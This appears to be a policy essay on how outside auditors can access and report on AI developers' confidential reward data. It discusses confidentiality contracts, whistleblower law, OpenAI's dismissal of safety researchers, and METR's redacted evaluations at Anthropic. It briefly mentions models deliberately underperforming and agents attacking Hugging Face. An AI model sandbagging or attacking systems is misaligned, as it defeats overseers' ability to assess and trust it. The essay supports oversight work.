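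Security firms are the closest match to AI auditors. Many countries license neither, so the main restraints are the contract and the firm's reputation. In the United States, anyone who deliberately steals a trade secret can go to prison for up to ten years, but only if they intend to benefit someone other than the owner. An auditor who carelessly mentions a grader's point values at a conference has probably broken only a contract.

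Contract damages are a weak deterrent for two reasons. First, the developer has to prove where the leak came from, and a rival that adopts a better scoring rule leaves no record comparable to that of a share trade. Giving each reader a slightly different copy, an old way to trace leaks, does not work well in an audit because the altered prompt would no longer match the hash the company recorded at the start of training. Second, a nonprofit the size of METR could not repay a developer for the loss of most of an unreleased model, though insurance might cover part of it. This is another reason to keep such a reward model on the company's own machines.

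If an agreement sets a large penalty for every breach, auditors will leave out of their reports any sentence that might count as one. Fixed penalties should therefore apply only to deliberate or reckless disclosure, and never to a passage the company has had the chance to review.

The quickest sanction for a leak is loss of access, but developers can also use it to punish criticism. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report would lose business. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on America's accounting oversight board, with standards approved by the government and the power to revoke accreditation. A developer that suspected a leak could complain to that body, which would hear both sides and judge whether the auditor had leaked secrets or only criticised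 the developer before deciding whether to revoke its accreditation.

Governments could also send their own staff, who would bring legal duties of secrecy. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine American audit regimes and found that public bodies play a larger role when the information is sensitive, the risks are serious and uncertain, and checking is expensive. Public bodies are heavily involved at every stage of auditing aircraft, while for the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the government oversees only the auditors. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests that need access to a model's internals, and that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked well, so their evidence is a better guide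 to what governments usually do with sensitive audits than to what they should do.

### What the audit laws provide

American law has begun to recognise AI auditors without giving them a general right to see reward data. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. CNBC describes one as a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other as a state registry of AI auditors. Registration does not by itself entitle an auditor to see a company's files, but a registry can help a developer check an applicant, and the threat of removal could become a real sanction.

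An earlier California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report how far outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. A developer may remove trade secrets from these documents if it describes what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keeps the complete version for five years. The law does not require developers to disclose grader prompts to anyone.

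The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would also provide for independent verification organisations, a provision OpenAI has supported. The White House accord of September commits its signatories to outside review, but it is voluntary, and Reuters notes that it does not specify how the reviews should work.

The European Union's Code of Practice goes further. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to give them enough access, information and time to do the work. One exception covers a developer that searched early and still found nobody suitable, so very strict vetting rules could excuse a company from outside evaluation. The code concerns tests of a model's capabilities and behavior, so a signatory could probably satisfy it without showing an evaluator its reward data.

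The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers than the code gives private auditors. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of their training methods, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, and supply it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The last item comes close to a description of reward data, although a company could argue that a summary is enough and need not include the text of its grader prompts. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code, which might include scoring code. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

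In return, the Act binds everyone involved in applying it, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. EU officials also have a general duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their posts. A developer therefore has a weaker secrecy objection to a request from the Commission than to one from a private auditor not bound by a confidentiality agreement.

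### What a confidentiality agreement can and cannot forbid

For most audits, no statute binds the auditors to secrecy, so the contract still has to. The organisation and each person who will read the material should sign it, so that people remain bound if they change jobs. It should cover grader prompts and training decisions for as long as they remain secret, and specify which channels the auditors may use to discuss them.

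The hardest clause covers what auditors remember. Some commercial agreements let people use any general knowledge they remember, and auditors will want this freedom because clients hire them mostly for their experience. An auditor who has found line 8 will look for similar penalties in every health grader afterwards, which benefits the public. The agreement can allow auditors to remember kinds of fault while forbidding them to repeat a company's point values, wording, data sources or reasons for a choice.

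Confidentiality terms can also give a company a say over what auditors publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard secrecy agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information (METR, 2026).

A secrecy agreement cannot override the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act also protects disclosure in court papers filed under seal. These protections extend to contractors and consultants, so they can cover an auditor. If an employer's agreement with such a person omits notice of these protections, the employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from them under the Act.

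A separate rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to obstruct a report to it about a possible breach of securities law. If a company told investors that no grader penalises medical referrals, and an auditor found line 8, the auditor could report the matter to the Commission whatever the contract's terms. A private agreement also cannot excuse the auditor from obeying a court order to testify, though a judge can limit who hears the testimony.

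These protections do not cover talking to a journalist. They also depend on a suspected violation of law, and most faults in reward data are probably legal. Training a chatbot not to mention doctors, for example, may be unwise but legal. Current and former AI employees made this objection in an open letter in June 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they argued that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks were not yet regulated.

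California's 2025 law protects a developer's employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. An auditor employed by another organization may not be covered. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who work for contractors, but only when they report breaches of the law. An audit agreement can fill the gap by naming a regulator whom the auditor may always approach in confidence about a serious danger.

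### The OpenAI dismissals

Rules for auditors need matching rules for the employees who talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face.

The most detailed account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing information about the design of its models to an outside researcher. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had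 helped METR read the agents' logs. Some of the three had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

Two of the three fired researchers connected their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI had instead accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, though she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

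OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in a public letter. The company told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

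The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers say they received no written explanation. A company is entitled to discipline staff who discuss secrets through channels it has forbidden. But when an employee's job is to talk to auditors, everyone needs to know in advance which subjects and channels are allowed, and Korbak has since called for clear rules on this. He also says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He has a stake in the dispute, but such fear is predictable when a company dismisses people without explaining why publicly. That fear would badly hurt an audit of reward data, since the person who knows why someone added line 8 is usually an employee.

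The two companies have since set opposite defaults. Under the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research in November, the assessors may talk freely only to employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture.

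Anthropic's rule is better for an audit of reward data because it makes the company specify which subjects are secret, while OpenAI's gives the company advance notice of who wants to talk. Anthropic could still add grader prompts to its exceptions, so an auditor should ask for the complete list before signing. The agreement should also require the company to tell the auditors if it dismisses or reassigns one of their contacts during the audit, so they can find out whether they have lost a source.

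## Embedded auditors and the redaction of their reports

An embedded auditor works inside the company for weeks or months with nearly the same access as its staff. A company that agrees to this has already accepted the risk of showing its secrets to an outsider, so it objects instead to what the outsider may publish. Depending on the terms, redaction (removing passages from a report at the company's demand before publication) can protect the company's methods and still let readers learn about a fault. In the most important case so far, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

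### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, METR for the first time judged redactions that Anthropic had made to one of Anthropic's own reports. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. It gave METR both the complete text and the version it meant to publish, and asked for public comment on the differences. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the redactions on their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

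The redactions were small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how one generation differs from another, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, so readers could see that the rest of the text was complete. It said the redactions were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the redacted passages and thought that publishing them would have brought little benefit or done harm.

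The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment covered Anthropic's grounds for ruling out a dramatic gain in ability from one model to the next. These included an estimate of "effective compute", the computing power needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR recommended a summary of this material. The published version stated that Anthropic had shared such an estimate but did not give the figure, so readers knew what kind of evidence existed and who had checked it.

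In the pilot, METR also asked Anthropic how much training pressure could have affected what the models write in their chains of thought. It objected to Anthropic's claim that its efforts to train Opus 4 for reliable work would make deliberate underperformance very difficult. Anthropic had not described the training, and METR replied that training focused on short tasks might do little to prevent underperformance on long ones. An auditor with the graders and a list of training tasks could have checked this, though METR classed the issue as minor.

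An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version lists 12, three significant. METR says that Anthropic dealt with some of its points by changing the report or supplying information, and that some of the remaining issues were new. Resolving issues this way is a good reason for the number to fall, but readers can't tell from the totals alone whether METR also softened anything.

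METR handled this better in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, each with an appendix on the differences, so readers can compare the two (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), there were no specific redactions to comment on that time, although METR also drew on non-public evidence. That evidence included material from its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic had supplied five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

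METR has criticised Anthropic's public risk report despite having access to a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

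### The dispute over who controls the text

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had privately sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in some of its talks appeared to have changed.

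Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

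The people who described the talks were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, since a right to approve new firms' reports is editorial control. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but nearly everything an auditor of reward data learns is confidential, so the clause would let the company decide which findings the auditor can publish.

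Evaluators had already set out minimum conditions in a public letter in September, signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR added its own proposals on 14 October. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, they include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Timely publication matters because a company with no right to block a report could still spend months reviewing it, and might replace the model in the meantime.

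### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The company said it was developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
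| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

In the upper two tiers, Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, and the evaluator can question them in public without revealing the withheld information. Anthropic also said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. These terms are much better than those in the contract Reuters saw.

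The first tier is weaker. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. A trial period is reasonable for a firm that has never handled such material, but it gives the firm a reason to soften its criticism, since Anthropic decides whether it moves up. Fixed criteria for moving up, such as two reviews without a breach of confidence, would reduce that pressure.

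Company hardware reduces the risk of a leak from the auditor's own systems. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A grader prompt kept only on an Anthropic laptop would not have been exposed in either incident.

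CNA lists three things that remain off limits to METR, namely customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Its account of Anthropic's announcement does not mention graders, reward models or preference data, so it does not settle whether METR can see them. The three exclusions would affect each kind of reward data differently:

- A grader prompt falls under none of them, so METR should be able to read one if Anthropic's risk assessment teams can.
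- A preference dataset might contain customers' conversations, which Anthropic could withhold. Comparisons that it paid labellers to write are not customer data.
- A reward model's architecture would be off limits, but METR could still send it test answers and read the scores.

METR has the same access as the risk assessment teams, so its access could have the same gaps. An auditor who negotiates similar terms should explicitly ask for reward data.

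### METR's November assessment

The assessment that METR published on 5 November came from an older project, so it did not test the new terms. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that project as separate from the embedded evaluators. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

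METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, also with much uncertainty.

The terms gave Anthropic far more control than the October arrangement does. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed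 to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

METR's report has a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR warns that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to hide. The table below is a partial reconstruction from METR's summary, press accounts and the long extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

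| Subject | What readers can see | What Anthropic held back |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Benchmark scores growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Some more detailed estimates |
| Causes | Mostly the use of AI, and no faster growth in training compute | Exactly what is driving the speed-up |
| Possible bottlenecks | METR saw none likely to stop progress within 12 months | The analysis of them |
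| METR's access | A summary list of ten kinds of data | The detailed description |

Two items on that list are close to reward data. METR saw historical figures on efficiency and model strength in RL, as well as sample tasks and "rubric answers" for Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The RL figures concern how well training works, not what it rewards. The rubric answers are for testing models, and it is unclear from the list whether Anthropic also trains on them. The list includes no reward models, training graders or preference datasets. METR didn't need them for its question, and because Anthropic redacted the detailed description, readers cannot tell whether METR saw any.

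Anthropic also withheld relevant information from METR itself in a small number of cases, when it judged the information too sensitive to share. METR's roughly 15 interviews also excluded particularly sensitive topics. These gaps are harder to assess than redactions, because METR can tell readers whether a redacted passage it has read affects a conclusion but can only guess about information it never received.

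The redactions were the biggest problem where the evidence was least clear. METR says much of the missing material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so an outsider with the same material might reasonably have reached a different conclusion. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

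Even so, the published part was enough for outsiders to dispute the company's account. Readers could see benchmark results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic gave METR the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for these models, which differ from its internal ones. Anthropic's published estimate of the acceleration had been 1.7 times, and the newer models raised it to 1.9.

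In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra uses the public version of the report to argue that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She contrasts this with the company's statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give other developers a roadmap and so worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a serious argument, because a research method that doubles the pace of progress may take only a sentence to describe. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. An outsider cannot tell whether a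 particular redaction was made for safety or for commercial reasons.

The trade-secret argument is much weaker for most faults in reward data than for the reasons behind a grader's design, because those faults don't reveal a method that a rival could use.

### OpenAI's redactions

OpenAI's redactions have usually removed less from METR's reports, at least by METR's account. When a reader asked about the 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in an online comment. They were some details of a checklist OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none had affected the conclusions. The list was easy to provide and more useful than a general assurance, because readers could judge whether the missing items sounded important.

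METR and Redwood Research wrote a report on the Hugging Face attack after six days of visits, and OpenAI redacted non-public information from that report too. Reuters reports that the researchers edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings, but said that they had also been concerned that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

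Limits on redaction would not reveal that kind of restraint, because the auditor holds back before the company asks for anything. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up in return for privileged access. The researchers deserve credit for disclosing their restraint, and their disclosure suggests that other auditors hold back without saying so.

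If OpenAI does what it told Reuters in October, its practice will have changed since June, when its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's new position is still weaker than Anthropic's. OpenAI lets evaluators disclose "major" redactions, but does not specify who decides what is major or whether an evaluator may dispute a redaction. The assessments that OpenAI assigned to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November should show how the policy works. An assessor who wants to examine rewards at OpenAI should first get a contract that settles who decides and whether the assessor may dispute the decision.

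### How a reader can judge a redacted report

The cases above suggest four rules for an audit agreement. Existing arrangements already include parts of each rule, but no company has yet combined them.

The company should name the categories of information it may redact before the audit starts, and the report should mark each gap with its category. For reward data, suitable categories would be point values, the wording of prompts, suppliers, plans for unreleased products, users' personal data, and details that would help someone attack the model. "Any non-public information", the term used in METR's November assessment, is too broad to limit redactions. "Information that could accelerate other developers" is better because it gives a purpose, but a company could stretch it to cover almost any successful training method.

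The auditor should also state how each redaction affects the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins with one sentence saying that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. That is enough when little is missing. When a company has removed most of the best evidence, the auditor could give two levels of confidence for each finding, so that readers know how much of it rests on trust. For example, an auditor might be 95% sure of a fault after seeing the unredacted evidence but think the published evidence alone would justify 60%. The same passage should list what the company refused to show the auditor.

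A right to dispute redactions protects the auditor from an unreasonable company. METR can now question Anthropic's redactions publicly, which puts some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation. But readers can't judge a dispute over a passage they haven't seen, so someone else has to decide it. The arbitrator suggested earlier for notes from a reading room could do this too, and the company would have to justify each redaction. After a set deadline, the auditor should be allowed to publish the report with the disputed passages blank and labelled as disputed.

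The last rule is that a second reader, independent of both sides, reads the complete report under a secrecy agreement and publishes a short opinion on whether the public version gives a fair picture. METR did this for Anthropic's own report in 2025. When the auditor writes the report, someone else has to fill this role. A colleague who did not work on the audit may not be available, since METR (2026) limits its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it only under codenames.

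A public authority with a duty of secrecy, such as the EU's AI Office, would be a good second reader. In the United States, thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report, which would be slower and more hostile. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), it had not done so for the August report. The trust is too close to Anthropic to be the second reader itself, but it could appoint one.

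The second reader should receive the auditor's first draft as well as the final version. Comparing the two would show whether the auditor dropped or softened a criticism after hearing from the company, which a list of redactions cannot show. The extra risk of a leak is small, because the second reader sees a report of perhaps a hundred pages and none of the underlying datasets.

### A finding about the health grader

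Suppose an embedded auditor finds line 8 of the health chatbot's grader prompt, which penalizes sending users elsewhere. The auditor's draft makes five claims, and the company asks to redact all of them as confidential. An arbitrator applying these rules might decide as follows.

| Claim in the draft | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One grader penalises answers that recommend a doctor | Publish | It gives rivals no method and concerns a released product |
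| The penalty is 2 points out of 10 | Redact | Point values are an agreed category |
| The share of test answers recommending a doctor fell from 60% to 20% within three days | Publish | It describes the effect on users, and outsiders can test the current chatbot |
| The other nine lines, quoted in full | Redact | The wording is an agreed category, and the finding does not need it |
| Staff added line 8 after an earlier model became evasive | Publish in general terms | The reason matters, but the details of the failed run could help a rival |

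The published finding could then read: "One grader used to train the health chatbot lowered the score of answers that recommended a doctor. The company added this rule to discourage evasive answers. In our tests, the share of answers recommending a doctor fell from 60% to 20% within three days. We have withheld the size of the penalty and the rest of the grader's wording, and neither affects our conclusion."

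Under the terms of METR's November assessment, the company could have reduced this to a statement that the auditor had found a significant fault in a health grader and that the evidence was redacted. That would still alert a regulator, who could ask for the rest. But a user with a three-day headache would not learn that the chatbot may not mention a doctor.

The auditor could also give the grader a codename, as METR's November report does with Anthropic's unreleased models, and use the same name in every later report. If "Grader 4" appeared a year later with the same fault, readers would know without seeing the prompt that the company had not repaired it.
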